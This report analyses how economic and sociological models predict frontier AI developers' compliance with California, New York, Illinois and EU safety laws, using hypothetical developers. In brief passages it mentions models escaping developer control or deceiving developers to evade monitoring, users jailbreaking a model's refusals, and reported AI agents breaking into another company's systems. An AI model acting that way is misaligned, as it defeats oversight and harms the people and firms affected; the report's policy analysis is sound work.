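# How well behavioural models predict frontier AI developers' compliance with safety regulation

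## What counts as compliance, and what the models are asked to predict

Frontier AI developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Between 2024 and 2026, the European Union, California, New York and Illinois adopted laws to keep these models from contributing to catastrophes, for instance by helping someone build a biological weapon or by escaping their developer's control. The laws mostly require each developer to write down how it assesses and limits the danger, publish that document, follow it, and tell the authorities when something goes wrong. They contain little about how to build a safe model.

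A law like this works only if legislators correctly guess how a handful of very rich, fast-moving companies will respond. If they cap a fine at $1 million, they are guessing that the sum is large enough to make companies comply, or that something else will, such as reputation, staff opinion or a sense that the law is fair. If they allow 15 days for reporting an incident, they are guessing that companies will look for incidents in the first place. Theories from economics, sociology and psychology about why people and firms obey rules might turn such guesses into forecasts. How far they can do so depends on what counts as compliance and what the theories are used to predict.

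### The four laws

California was the first American state to act. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026, according to the law firm DLA Piper's *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025). The act, reproduced in full in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), covers anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Its heavier duties apply to "large" developers, whose revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year.

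A large developer must publish a frontier AI framework, which describes how it assesses and limits catastrophic risk. The act defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The framework must address ten topics, including the thresholds at which a capability counts as dangerous and the protection of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief would need to run it). The developer largely decides what to promise on each topic, but it violates the law if it breaks those promises. John Bailey defends this approach in AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), arguing that the technology changes too fast for prescriptive rules to keep up.

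New York's RAISE Act borrows most of California's language. Unlike California's law, the text in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires a framework that describes the developer's practices "in detail" and sets up an office within the Department of Financial Services to receive reports and make further rules. Governor Kathy Hochul signed a first version in December 2025 and the final one on March 27, 2026 (Wiley, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). The final version cut the maximum fines to a tenth of their earlier level, which Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* gives as $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, so any compliance forecast based on the size of the December fines would have needed revising.

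Illinois added an outside check with SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on July 6, 2026. Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* notes that many of the act's duties begin only in 2028, a year after it takes effect. From 2028, large developers must hire an independent auditor every year. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor and developer may not have a financial interest in each other, the fee may not depend on the result, and the developer must publish the auditor's report, with redactions, within 30 days of receiving it. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) presents this as a move away from relying only on developers' own reports.

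The EU's AI Act has a lower threshold, covering models trained with 10^25 operations or more. Most developers plan to show that they comply by signing the EU's Code of Practice, which sets out steps a provider can take. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), the research organisation METR's guide for laboratory staff, lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI among the signatories of the code's safety chapter. Meta declined to sign and must demonstrate compliance by other adequate means. The guide gives August 2026 as the start of enforcement by the European Commission. Article 101 of the AI Act, as adopted in 2024, sets the maximum fine.

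| Law | Who must comply | Main duties | Deadline for reporting incidents | Maximum fine | Enforcer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 (in force January 1, 2026) | Developers above 10^26 operations; heavier duties above $500 million revenue | Publish and follow a framework; publish a transparency report with each new model; send summaries of risk from internal use | 15 days; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | $1 million per violation | Attorney General |
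| New York RAISE Act (in force January 1, 2027) | Same thresholds, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York | As in California, with a detailed framework; disclosure statement every two years | 72 hours; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation; $1,000 a day for a missing disclosure statement | Attorney General; Department of Financial Services for the daily fine |
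| Illinois SB 315 (in force January 1, 2027; framework and audit from January 1, 2028) | Same thresholds | As in California, plus a yearly independent audit and a yearly disclosure statement | 72 hours; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation; $1,000 a day for a missing disclosure statement | Attorney General; state emergency management agency for the daily fine |
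| EU AI Act, duties for the largest general-purpose models | Developers at or above 10^25 operations with a model deployed in the EU, unless the AI Office grants a waiver | Assess and limit systemic risk; under the Code, also secure the model and engage outside evaluators | Under the Code, 2 days (critical infrastructure), 5 (serious cyber breach), 10 (death), 15 (other serious harm) | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | European Commission |

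The main penalty clauses of all three state acts apply only to large developers, although smaller frontier developers also have to report incidents and publish basic facts about each model. The states also define a reportable incident narrowly. Three of the four kinds require that harm has already occurred. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, outside a test, in a way that raises catastrophic risk. In California, a developer would not have to report the theft of a model's weights by itself if nobody was injured, whereas the EU's Code would give the developer five days to report it.

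### How a developer can respond

Formal compliance means doing what the text of a rule requires, such as publishing a document on time. Substantive compliance means serving the rule's purpose, which here is to lower the risk that the document describes. A company that writes its own standard can easily comply formally without complying substantively.

An invented developer, Larkfield, has $2 billion in revenue and a model above the threshold. It publishes a framework that covers all ten topics. On biological weapons, it promises to test every new model before release and to hold back any that gives a novice "substantial" help. It then spends two days testing the version it intends to sell, which refuses most questions about pathogens. The score is therefore low, and Larkfield releases the model with a report that describes the test accurately. A month later, users find a phrasing that gets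 past the refusals, and the model gives them a good deal of information about pathogens. Larkfield has not missed a deadline, lied or broken a promise, yet the risk is about what it would have been without the law.

It is not obvious which of the four laws would catch this. New York's requirement for detail might make Larkfield explain its test more fully. The Illinois auditor would have to assess Larkfield's internal controls, but would otherwise compare the company's conduct with the statute and the company's own framework, and find that it complied with both. The Code of Practice comes closest to catching the problem. As Kodama and Chen describe it, evaluators should have adequate access to the model, which may include a version with minimal guardrails, and the Code recommends at least 20 business days for the work. If a later model did cross Larkfield's threshold, the company could raise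 the threshold. The state acts do not forbid this, provided that the developer publishes the new framework and a justification within 30 days.

A developer can also comply in substance but break the rule, for example by spending an extra month making a dangerous model safe and then posting its transparency report two days after release. A researcher who counted violations would rank that developer below Larkfield.

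Larkfield's pattern is close to what sociologists call symbolic compliance, in which an organisation adopts policies and creates offices that signal obedience but changes little in practice. An example would be appointing a chief safety officer who has no power to stop a release.

Other responses affect whether the rule constrains a developer at all, more than how the developer interprets it. A developer can delay. California lets it set its own "reasonable" schedule for the summaries of internal risk, whereas New York's office has to agree to the schedule. A developer can also conceal an incident without lying. California's 15-day reporting period starts when the developer discovers an incident, so it doesn't start if the company never investigates a strange log. In New York and Illinois, the period starts once the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred,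 which makes it harder to avoid reporting by not investigating. Finally, a developer can sue, for instance by arguing that federal law displaces the state's.

A developer can lobby before or after a bill passes. A California State Assembly analysis of SB 53 lists Anthropic among the bill's supporters and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress among its opponents. It lists three more business associations as opposed unless the bill was amended. So there may be no single industry response to predict. Finally, a developer can withhold a product. The EU's duties apply to models deployed in the EU, so a company that keeps a model out of Europe avoids them for that model but gives up the European market.

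A company can combine these responses. In the same quarter, it might file every document on time, challenge the law in court and lobby for its repeal. The question "did it comply?" then has no yes-or-no answer, so forecasters have to specify which response they are predicting.

### What a model could predict

A behavioural model is a theory that derives what a person or firm will do from stated causes such as penalties, norms or beliefs. A prediction is a statement about conduct, fixed before anyone observes it. Someone can predict on a hunch that Larkfield will comply, without using a model, or may use a model only to explain why it didn't comply last year.

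Some predictions are much more specific than others. In New York and Illinois, for example, fines rise from $1 million for a first violation to $3 million for each later one. The least specific prediction is that developers will reoffend less often than they would under a flat cap, which gives only the direction of the effect. A prediction about the size of the effect might be that the rising scale halves the share of late incident reports. One can also try to predict which firms will break the rule, or when, perhaps in the weeks before a big release.

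Lawmakers and enforcers need different items from this list. A legislature choosing between two drafts of a clause that cost the same needs to know only the direction of the effect. A legislature setting the amount of a fine also needs to know the size of the effect. An attorney general with a small staff wants to know which developers to watch, and when.

Correct forecasts also differ in how strongly they support a theory. A random guess about whether violations will rise or fall is right half the time, and common sense does better, since few people expect higher fines to produce more violations (though some psychological theories allow for it). If all the rival theories predict fewer violations, a fall in violations does not favour any of them. Identifying the one offender among five developers is harder, because a random guess is right one time in five, so a theory that repeatedly predicted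 the offender correctly would deserve some trust.

Fitting a theory to past conduct proves much less. If Larkfield publishes its framework on time, an economist can explain that it feared the fine, and if it publishes late, that the fine was too small. Unless the economist said beforehand how large a fine would suffice, the theory fits either outcome and could not have helped the lawmaker. Statistical models can have the same problem. A formula with five adjustable weights can usually reproduce the records of five companies exactly, whether or not the weights mean anything, and there are not many more frontier developers than that to study. Researchers can address this by setting the weights on one group of firms or years and testing them on another, or by publishing a dated forecast and waiting for the outcome. Some legal scholars doubt that theories of compliance would pass such tests.

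Even a forecast made in advance has to beat something. The natural rival is the guess that firms will do what they did last year, which needs no theory and is often right. Say that five developers each owe four quarterly summaries, 20 in all, and that this guess correctly calls 18 of them as on time or late. A theory that calls 17 correctly can boast of 85% accuracy and is worse than having no theory. One that calls 19 correctly has removed half of the simple guess's errors:

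(19 − 18) / (20 − 18) = 0.5

That rests on a single filing, so it is less impressive than it sounds. With so few companies, it will take years to tell a good theory from a lucky one.

A new law has no compliance record, so the simple guess that developers will keep doing what they did before has to rely on their voluntary conduct. The California legislature found in SB 53 that the major developers had already made publishing frameworks an industry best practice, although not all of them reported consistently or sufficiently. Anyone who assumed that habits persist would therefore have expected most large developers to publish in 2026 even without the threat of a fine, so publication alone is weak evidence that the law changed anything. A behavioural model improves on this guess when it correctly predicts a change, such as a developer publishing for the first time, or one that always published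 stopping when a competitor pulls ahead.

Outsiders can score such forecasts only against public information. Frameworks and transparency reports are public, but incident reports are exempt from public records requests in all three states. The agencies that receive them will publish only anonymised totals, starting in January of 2027 in California, 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois. Outsiders will therefore be unable to check a forecast about which developer reported late, or when, unless an attorney general sues or the company discloses the matter. A rise in the totals would also be hard to interpret, because it could mean that developers have become more honest or that their models have become more dangerous.

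## Economic models: penalties, detection and competition

Economists usually start by assuming that a company breaks a rule when doing so is profitable. This assumption gives a simple condition that can be checked against the fines in the four laws.

### The deterrence condition

The condition comes from the economist Gary Becker, who first published it in 1968. According to the reprinted *Crime and Punishment* (Becker, 1974), a person commits an offence if the expected utility of doing so exceeds the utility of spending the same time and resources on something else. Utility is the value a person places on an outcome. In this view, criminals have much the same motives as everyone else but face different benefits and costs.

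Let Y be what the offender gets from the offence, f the punishment converted into money, and p the probability of conviction. The expected utility of offending is then

EU = p × U(Y − f) + (1 − p) × U(Y)

A risk-neutral offender cares only about the average amount of money, so the right-hand side shrinks to Y − pf. If the best lawful alternative brings in Y₀, the offence pays when Y − pf is greater than Y₀. Writing g for the extra gain from breaking the rule (Y − Y₀) and F for the size of the sanction, a firm complies when

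g < pF

Only the product of p and F matters to a risk-neutral firm, so a 10% chance of a $100 million fine deters it as much as a 1% chance of a $1 billion fine. Catching offenders costs the state money, whereas raising a fine costs almost nothing. Becker therefore concluded that the cheapest policy against risk-neutral offenders is a tiny chance of an enormous penalty, but he noted that judges and juries may be unwilling to convict under such large penalties.

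People who like risk respond more to a change in the probability of punishment (p), and people who dislike it respond more to a change in the size of the penalty (F). Becker inferred that offenders liked risk because, in the crime statistics of his day, the probability of conviction usually had the larger effect. A big company whose shareholders also own many other companies should be close to risk-neutral about any fine it can easily afford, but only experiments and inspection records can show whether firms behave that way.

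### What the condition predicts under each law

Ashby, a hypothetical developer, has a turnover of $20 billion. In its framework, it promises three weeks of testing by outside experts before each release. Skipping this step for the next model would save $30 million, so g is $30 million.

Skipping the test would violate Ashby's own framework, and the penalty for that under SB 53, reproduced in Counsel Stack's *California Statutes* (2026), is up to $1 million per violation. If Ashby is certain to be caught and the court counts one violation, the company pays $1 million and keeps $29 million. Even certain detection therefore deters it only if the court counts more than 30 violations. With a 10% chance of being caught, the court would have to count more than 300. In New York and Illinois, where later violations cost up to $3 million each, 11 violations would be enough under certain detection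 if the court treated ten of them as later violations.

The European Commission's *Article 101* sets out the EU's maximum fine of 3% of turnover, which is $600 million for Ashby. A 5% chance of that fine has an expected cost of $30 million, so complying is cheaper if the chance is any higher.

California considered larger fines. The California Legislature's analysis of SB 53 records that amendments cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million. Governor Newsom vetoed an earlier bill, SB 1047, in 2024. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, that bill would have capped the fine for a first violation at 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model, and the fine for later violations at 30%. The table assumes that Ashby spent $500 million on computing.

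| Rule | Maximum fine for one violation by Ashby | Chance of sanction needed to protect the $30 million step |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 as enacted | $1 million | No chance is high enough |
| SB 53 before amendment | $10 million | No chance is high enough |
| SB 1047, first violation | $50 million | Above 60% |
| SB 1047, later violation | $150 million | Above 20% |
| EU AI Act | $600 million | Above 5% |

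The table slightly overstates the EU's penalties because it uses maximum fines. To fine a provider, the European Commission must find that it acted intentionally or negligently, and then weigh the gravity and duration of the breach, proportionality, and any commitments the provider made under a code of practice. If Ashby expects to pay only a tenth of the maximum, the chance of a sanction must exceed 50% to deter it.

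Under SB 53, the bare model predicts that developers will perform the cheap, visible duties and skip the expensive, hidden ones. Writing a framework might cost Ashby $200,000 in staff time. Anyone can check whether the document is on the company's website, so detection is nearly certain and a $1 million fine is enough to make publishing worthwhile. Testing costs far more, and outsiders can't easily see whether it took place, so the model predicts that Ashby will publish its framework on time but won't do the testing it promised. Under the EU AI Act, the model predicts that Ashby will also do the testing, as long as it believes the chance of a full fine is above one in 20.

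Both predictions could be wrong. If Ashby spent the $30 million when only SB 53 applied and nobody could have noticed a failure to do so, it must have had a reason other than the expected fine.

### Adding reputation

One candidate is the business that a company loses when customers learn what it did. Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act*, a law firm's note on SB 53, lists loss of goodwill among AI users as a risk alongside the civil penalties. Let R stand for the profit that Ashby would lose if customers left, staff resigned or a government cancelled a contract. The company now complies when

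g < p(F + R)

With a 10% chance of sanction and a $1 million fine, Ashby tests its model if R exceeds $299 million, or about 1.5% of a year's turnover. With a 50% chance, R has to exceed only $59 million. Losing a few large customers could cost that much, so R can reverse the prediction that Ashby will skip the test under SB 53. The fine itself then hardly matters, since tripling it to $3 million would lower the R needed at a 10% chance only from $299 million to $297 million. The law deters Ashby mostly through the lawsuit, because customers learn from it that the company broke its word.

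A single p for both losses is a simplification. A newspaper may expose a breach that no regulator ever punishes, and a regulator may punish one that customers don't care about. If q is the chance that the public finds out, the condition is more accurately

g < pF + qR

Confidentiality matters in this version. A confidential incident report may help the regulator, but it does not raise q unless the regulator sues or somebody leaks it. R also depends on customers having a better alternative. If they distrust every developer equally, a scandal at Ashby may move little business to its rivals.

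When the law lets developers write their own frameworks, a company with a valuable reputation has a reason to keep its promises, but also a reason to make vague ones that nobody can accuse it of breaking. R may therefore improve compliance with the framework while weakening the framework itself. R is also hard to measure, and an analyst who picks its value after the event can explain any outcome, which is one of the complaints legal scholars make.

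A court can also reduce g directly by taking away the profit. In November 2026, California sued OpenAI under unfair competition and public nuisance law over AI agents that had broken into another company's systems. The state wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the practices at issue, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) reports that the state is also requesting a penalty of $2,500 per violation for each defendant. At that rate, Ashby would need to commit 12,000 violations for the penalty to match its saving, so the claim on profits could easily matter more.

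If Ashby must hand back g whenever a court sanctions it, it complies when g < p(F + R + g), which rearranges to

F + R > g(1 − p)/p

Taking back profits lowers the amount that F and R together need to exceed from $33.3 million to $3.3 million when the chance of sanction is 90%, and from $600 million to $570 million when it is 5%. It therefore works well against breaches that the authorities usually catch but does little to deter those they rarely catch.

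### When others bear the harm, or make the decision

So far g has included only the money saved by skipping the test, not the harm that could result. Suppose the test lowers the chance of a disaster by one in 1,000, and the disaster would do $100 billion of damage. The test then costs $30 million and prevents $100 million of expected harm. If Ashby bore all the damage, it would run the test even without a law. But nearly all of the damage would fall on other people. If Ashby bears 5% of it, skipping the test adds $5 million to its expected losses and still leaves it $25 million better off.

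A penalty can make Ashby give the strangers' $95 million the same weight as its own losses. For that, pF has to equal $95 million, which at a 10% chance of sanction means a fine of $950 million. A smaller fine would be enough to get Ashby to run this test, but the larger one would also lead it to take every other precaution that costs less than the harm it prevents, without a regulator having to list them.

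Letting victims sue can achieve the same thing only if the company can pay the damages. If Ashby would go bankrupt after paying $20 billion, a one-in-1,000 chance of a $100 billion judgment costs it only $20 million on average. That is less than the test costs, so it skips the test. Raising the damages to $200 billion would not change its decision, because it would still pay at most $20 billion. Economists call such a firm judgment-proof. A fine for skipping the test avoids the problem, because the regulator can impose it whether or not a disaster follows and can set it at an amount the company can pay.

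A moderate fine may not deter a developer that is about to run out of money. If it will close in six months unless its next model sells, it has little reason to protect its reputation beyond that date, and its creditors would bear much of the cost of any later fine. The deterrence model therefore predicts more violations from struggling developers than from rich ones, even though rich developers can more easily afford large fines.

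The model also treats a company as one person. SB 53 fines the developer, so the owners bear the cost, but a manager may decide whether to test. Suppose Ashby's head of product receives a $2 million bonus for releasing on time. If she skips the test, there is a 10% chance that someone finds out and she loses a job worth $5 million to her. She expects to lose $500,000 and gain $2 million, so she skips it. She would do so even under the EU's fine, when skipping the test saves the owners $30 million but costs them an average of $60 million in fines.

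Her colleague in charge of compliance gets no part of the saving and would be blamed for any breach, so he may insist on the test even when skipping it would be profitable for the owners. Whether the company obeys the rule can therefore depend on who must approve a release. To predict what the company will do, an economist needs to know what that person stands to gain or lose, and this information rarely appears in public documents.

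### Races between developers

For a developer with close rivals, skipping a test saves time as well as money. If releasing three weeks earlier raises Ashby's chance of dominating a new market by five percentage points, and dominating it is worth $10 billion, the expected gain is $500 million, which brings g to $530 million. The EU's maximum fine would then deter Ashby only if the chance of paying it exceeded 88%.

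The value of those three weeks depends on what rivals do, which is the subject of race models. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) uses evolutionary game theory, in which players copy whichever strategies are earning more. Teams develop AI in rounds and choose whether to work safely. An unsafe team moves s times as fast as a safe one but has a probability p_r of a disaster that destroys its winnings. Unsafe practices can spread simply because the teams using them are ahead, without any team reasoning about the future.

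The importance of speed depends heavily on the length of the race. A follow-up, *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020), sets the final prize at 10,000 and the benefit of intermediate advances at 4, with either 100 or a million rounds. The prize is therefore worth 100 per round in the short race, where speed matters most, but only 0.01 per round in the long race, where the intermediate benefits far outweigh it.

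In the short race, two equally fast teams split the prize, and a faster team takes all of it. Payoffs are per round, as shares of what the prize would be worth to a safe team. Two safe teams earn 1/2 each. An unsafe team with a safe rival earns s(1 − p_r), and the rival earns nothing. Two unsafe teams earn s(1 − p_r)/2 each. The table shows the results when unsafe teams are one and a half times as fast as safe ones.

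| Risk of disaster for an unsafe team | Both safe | Unsafe team with a safe rival | Safe team with an unsafe rival | Both unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.375 |
| 70% | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0 | 0.225 |
| 80% | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.15 |

At a 50% risk, a team earns more by being unsafe whatever its rival does, so both are unsafe and end up worse off than if both had been safe. At 70%, a team earns more by doing whatever it expects its rival to do. If half the teams in a large population are safe at that risk, the safe teams earn 0.25 on average and the unsafe ones about 0.34, so unsafe behaviour spreads. At 80%, the unsafe average falls to 0.225, and safe behaviour spreads without intervention.

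In general, the teams earn more if all of them are safe once the risk of disaster, p_r, exceeds 1 − 1/s, but safety spreads without regulation only once p_r exceeds 1 − 1/(3s). *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* treats the zone between these two boundaries as where a short race needs regulation. For teams that gain 50% in speed (s = 1.5), this zone runs from a 33% risk of disaster to a 78% risk. For teams that gain only 10% (s = 1.1), it runs from 9% to 70%.

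Within the zone, the type of regulation that would help depends on the level of risk. At a 70% risk, a law might work just by giving each developer assurance that the others will comply, which published frameworks and independent audits could provide. At 50%, only a penalty would work. Assurance would, if anything, make things worse, because racing is most profitable against a safe rival.

These results depend heavily on the model counting only the racing teams' payoffs. Its finding that a 30% risk of disaster needs no regulation means that the teams gain more from speed than they lose from disasters. People outside the race, who would share the disaster but not the prize, could reasonably disagree that regulation is unnecessary. Han and colleagues also model races with more than two teams, disasters that affect everyone, and longer-lasting consequences for teams that are found out.

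The results also depend heavily on the assumption that the loser gets nothing. If the second developer to reach a milestone can still build a profitable business, there is less to gain from arriving first, and so from cutting corners. Copying is a more plausible description of a large population of teams than of the handful of frontier developers, whose executives can watch each other and plan ahead. The values for the prize, speeds and risks are illustrative, and nobody has estimated them from the conduct of AI developers. The models show how competition could make an otherwise adequate fine ineffective, but not how often it does.

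### How a weak rule can reduce safety

The models discussed so far all suggest that a stricter rule produces at least as much safety as a weaker one if firms obey it. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) shows that when two firms contribute to the same product, a stricter rule can produce less safety than a weaker one even if they obey it.

One firm, the generalist, builds a general-purpose model. Another, the specialist, adapts it for a particular use, such as medical screening. The game has five steps:

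1. The regulator announces a minimum level of safety for one firm or both.
2. The firms bargain over how to share the revenue.
3. The generalist decides how much to invest in safety, or abandons the project.
4. The specialist decides how much safety to add, or abandons the project.
5. The product earns revenue, which the firms divide as agreed.

In the simplest version, revenue rises in proportion to the product's final safety, and each firm's cost is the square of the safety it adds, so each additional unit costs more than the last. Suppose the firms share revenue equally and all the other parameters equal 1. Without regulation, each firm then adds 0.25 units of safety, the product's final safety is 0.50, and each firm makes a profit of 0.1875.

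Now the regulator requires the specialist, but not the generalist, to deliver a product with safety of at least 0.49. The product was already safer than that, but the requirement makes it slightly less safe. The generalist now knows that the specialist must reach 0.49 even if it has to start from zero, so the generalist invests nothing and collects half the revenue, or 0.245. The specialist does all the work at a cost of 0.2401 and keeps a profit of 0.0049, just enough to keep it from withdrawing.

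With an equal split, any floor on the specialist between 0.375 and 0.50 produces the same response, so a floor of 0.38 would do more damage, cutting safety by almost a quarter. A floor below 0.375 changes nothing, because the generalist would rather keep investing than share the revenue from such a poor product. Laufer and colleagues prove that in every game of this kind where both firms receive part of the revenue, some weak floor backfires. In their own worked example, the firms also renegotiate their shares after learning of the floor of 0.49. The generalist ends up with about 88% of the revenue, the specialist's profit falls to zero, and safety again drops from 0.50 to 0.49.

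The next table applies the same formulas, with revenue split equally, to four sets of rules.

| Minimum safety required | Added by generalist | Final safety | Generalist's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 |
| Specialist 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.0049 |
| Generalist 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.55 | 0.185 | 0.2125 |
| Generalist 0.50, specialist 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

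In the last row, both firms would welcome regulation because they earn more than they would without it, and the product is twice as safe. They can't reach this result just by promising to. Once the generalist has invested 0.50, the specialist can raise its own profit to 0.3125 by stopping at a safety of 0.75, which would cut the generalist's profit to 0.125. The generalist can foresee this and would invest less. A legal minimum for both firms makes the promise credible, and Laufer and colleagues suggest that this may help explain why companies sometimes call for regulation of their own industry.

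The table also implies that a generalist should lobby for a weak rule that binds only its customers, and that its customers should oppose that rule. If the rule binds only the generalist, the positions reverse, though in this example the generalist loses very little. SB 53 is a rule of the second kind, since it binds frontier developers but not the firms that adapt their models, but Anthropic supported it. The model cannot account for this support because it contains only one generalist, and so leaves out any advantage a developer might gain from a rule that binds its rivals.

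The result depends mainly on two assumptions. The first is that customers pay more for a safer product. This is reasonable for a medical tool that makes fewer mistakes, but less so for protection against a biological attack on strangers. If revenue did not depend on safety at all, neither firm would invest in it voluntarily, so a weak floor would have no voluntary investment to displace. The second assumption is that firms obey the minimum whenever they stay in the market. The regulator's penalties are strict enough that a firm can only comply or give up the project. The model therefore excludes the possibility described by Becker's condition, that a firm breaks the rule and hopes not to be caught.

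Laufer and colleagues also used a computer to solve 49,686 games in which firms invest in performance as well as safety. Weak floors aimed mainly at the specialist still backfired in some of these games, and the highest combined profit again came from requiring 0.50 of the generalist and 1.00 of the specialist. The games use costs and revenues that the researchers chose, so they test how much the result depends on the model's details. They include no data on what any AI developer spent on safety before or after a law took effect.

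## Sociological and psychological models: norms, organisations and motives

Sociologists and psychologists have suggested reasons, beyond fines and lost business, why Ashby might run its promised $30 million test even if no outsider would notice it had skipped it. They have also suggested why a company that intends to run the test, and would profit from doing so, might still not run it.

These ideas come from studies of employers, pulp mills, taxpayers and a space shuttle launch. The predictions for Ashby are therefore inferences from each mechanism, and someone else might reasonably infer slightly different ones.

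### Copying other firms

In *The Iron Cage Revisited* (2000, first published in 1983), the sociologists DiMaggio and Powell describe three processes that make organisations similar. In the coercive process, a firm adopts a practice under pressure from the state or another organisation it depends on. In the mimetic process, managers who cannot tell what works copy an organisation that seems successful. In the normative process, professionals with the same training bring the same ideas to different employers. DiMaggio and Powell expect more copying where goals are ambiguous and the technology is uncertain.

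Frontier AI fits that description well. Nobody knows exactly how to measure whether an AI system would help a terrorist, and "safe enough" is an ambiguous goal. The model therefore predicts that developers' frameworks will converge. SB 53 lists ten topics that every large developer has to cover, so convergence on those topics would not support the prediction. A better test is whether frameworks converge where the law sets no requirement, such as on how many days outside experts get with an AI system. If Ashby's most respected rival gives them three weeks, Ashby will probably promise three weeks too, even if the experts need six for Ashby's own systems.

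In the race models of Han and colleagues, players copy whichever strategy earns more. In DiMaggio and Powell's model, firms may copy a practice because it looks respectable, even if it isn't profitable. Both expensive tests and weak ones could spread this way. DiMaggio and Powell's model therefore predicts how similar developers will be but not how safe, which limits its use to a legislator. It also suggests that the first few frameworks will matter more than later ones.

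### The social licence

Gunningham, Kagan and Thornton (2002) argue in *Social Licence and Environmental Protection* that a company must meet three sets of demands to keep operating: legal demands from the state, economic demands from customers and investors, and social demands from neighbours, campaigners and the press. They call the social demands the company's social licence, and these can rule out things that the law allows.

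The idea came from roughly 70 interviews about 14 pulp mills in the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. On average, the mills released only 37% of the water pollution their permits allowed. Managers at one mill feared bad publicity more than legal penalties. A manager at another said, "We have to continuously convince the public we have a right to exist."

Campaigners can damage a mill's reputation, take it to court or press the government for a stricter permit. The managers also had reason to think ahead, since many businesspeople had come to assume that any harm they caused would eventually become illegal.

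Much of the cost of losing a social licence is already included in R, the profit that a company loses when customers learn what it did. But R entered the deterrence condition as a cost of breaking the rule, and a social licence can also make lawful conduct costly. To cover this, an economic model would have to add the losses from public anger at lawful acts and the expected cost of the laws that such anger might produce.

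Most of the evidence for the mechanism is self-reported by managers. Gunningham and colleagues could not measure how much social pressure each mill faced, and they found it difficult to attribute any particular step a mill took to social pressure alone. They also picked some of the mills for their good or mediocre reputations, so the 37% figure may not hold for the whole industry.

The model predicts that a frontier developer will make an extra effort to control dangers that the public notices and can trace to the company. People who live near a pulp mill can smell it, but the public can't easily tell that Ashby has skipped a test, and the catastrophe that the test might have prevented has never happened. Ashby's staff are the nearest equivalent to the mill's neighbours, because they know whether the test took place and can resign or talk to a journalist. The social licence should therefore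 give more protection to a test that many employees know about than to one that two people run in private.

### Symbolic compliance

Lauren Edelman, a sociologist of law, studied how American employers responded to civil rights laws that banned discrimination but left it unclear what an employer had to do. In a 1992 article, *Legal Ambiguity and Symbolic Structures*, she argued that employers dealt with the ambiguity by creating visible offices and procedures. Edelman (2016) followed what happened to those procedures in *Working Law*, and her account can be set out in five steps:

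1. Personnel managers and lawyers tell employers what the law means and which policies would protect them.
2. The policies spread until almost every respectable employer has them.
3. Managers run the policies according to business priorities, for instance by treating a discrimination complaint as a personality clash.
4. Employees take their complaints to the company's own procedure, which can keep them out of court.
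5. Judges accept the procedure as evidence that the employer obeyed the law.

By the last step, employers have largely written the standard that judges apply to them. Edelman calls this legal endogeneity. *When Organizations Rule* (Edelman, Krieger and colleagues, 2011) examined this step and found that grievance procedures and anti-harassment policies influence what judges regard as compliance. But the cycle can fail at this step. Some courts have held employers liable despite their procedures, according to *Organizations and Law*, a Talking About Organizations podcast episode on Edelman's work.

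SB 53 starts near the end of this cycle, because it lets the developer write much of the standard from the beginning. The model predicts that Ashby will appoint a head of safety, publish a long framework and run a test that satisfies its wording but would rarely stop a release. It also predicts that other developers will do much the same, and that in a few years an attorney general will accept the industry's usual practice as adequate testing.

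Becker's condition also predicts that Ashby will publish the framework and do too little testing, but the two models disagree about the remedy. In Becker's model, a large enough fine would make Ashby test properly. In Edelman's account, a larger fine may only produce more paperwork, because the people who impose it have come to regard the paperwork as compliance. This can happen without anyone at Ashby being cynical, since its lawyers may sincerely believe that a three-week test that cannot delay anything is what the law requires.

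### How a company stops seeing a risk

Some companies break rules, or cause disasters without breaking any, because the people in charge do not see the danger. The sociologist Diane Vaughan gave the best-known account of this in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). The space shuttle Challenger broke up shortly after launch in January 1986, killing seven people, because rubber rings failed to seal a joint in one of its booster rockets. Rings had come back damaged from earlier flights, although the design allowed for no damage. Each time, engineers investigated, found a reason to think the rings would still hold, and classed the damage as an acceptable risk. They then compared the next damaged ring with earlier damaged ones instead of with the original design.

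Engineers at the company that made the space shuttle Challenger's boosters argued against launching on an unusually cold morning, but they couldn't prove their case and their managers overruled them. Vaughan found that the managers had largely followed NASA's procedures. They had gradually come to treat signs of danger as normal, which she called the normalisation of deviance. A regulator who looked only for broken rules would have missed this.

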